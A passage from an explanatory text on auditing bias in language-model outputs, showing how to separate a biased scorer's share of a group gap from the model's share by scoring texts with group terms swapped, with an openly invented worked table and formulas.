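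There is much less evidence on languages other than English. Yadav's encoders are multilingual, but both tests were in English. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) examines gender and racial disparities in several languages, but in encoders that compare text with images, so its results may not carry over to text scorers.

Swapping gender is also harder in many languages. In Spanish, changing the nurse in "La enfermera está cansada" (the nurse is tired) from a woman to a man gives "El enfermero está cansado", which alters three of the four words. BERTScore could fall just because so many tokens changed. A fair test would compare each version with a paraphrase of it in the same gender.

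### Separating the scorer's share from the model's

If a scorer is biased toward one group, the gap between groups' scores in an audit combines the scorer's bias with the language model's. An evaluator can estimate the two parts by scoring every text twice, once as written and once with the group terms swapped.

Suppose a model writes about groups A and B. The table gives invented average sentiment scores for three possible audits.

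| | False gap | Mixed gap | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about A, as written | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Texts about A, with B's terms | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Texts about B, with A's terms | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Texts about B, as written | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Gap in the audit (A minus B)** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.00** |
| Scorer's share | 0.10 | 0.06 | -0.06 |
| Model's share | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

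An ordinary audit would use only the texts as written, so it would report the same gap of 0.10 in the first two cases. In the first, the model wrote equally positive texts about both groups, and the whole gap came from the scorer. In the third, the model wrote less positively about B, but the scorer favored B by the same amount, so the audit would report no gap.

To calculate the shares, let $s_{AB}$ be the average score of texts written about A but carrying B's terms, and define the other three averages in the same way. Then

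$$\text{scorer's share} = \frac{(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BA} - s_{BB})}{2}$$

$$\text{model's share} = \frac{(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{AB} - s_{BB})}{2}$$

The first formula compares identical texts with different group terms, and the second compares different texts with the same terms. The shares add up to the gap in the audit, $s_{AA} - s_{BB}$. If the two differences inside a formula are far apart, the effect of a group term on the score depends on the rest of the text, and a single average is a poor summary. The toxicity classifier that ignored negative statements about disabled people would produce a pattern like this.

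The estimate also depends on the text still making sense after the swap. A text about the first woman to hold an office makes little sense if "woman" is changed to "man", so someone should read a sample and remove such cases. Names need particular care with dictionary scorers. VADER has no rating for "he" or "she", but it scores the name Joy as a positive word.

To test for dialect bias, the evaluator has to translate whole texts rather than swap a few words. People who speak both dialects should then check that each pair has the same meaning and tone. Otherwise, a translation that makes a joke sound angrier would be mistaken for bias in the scorer.
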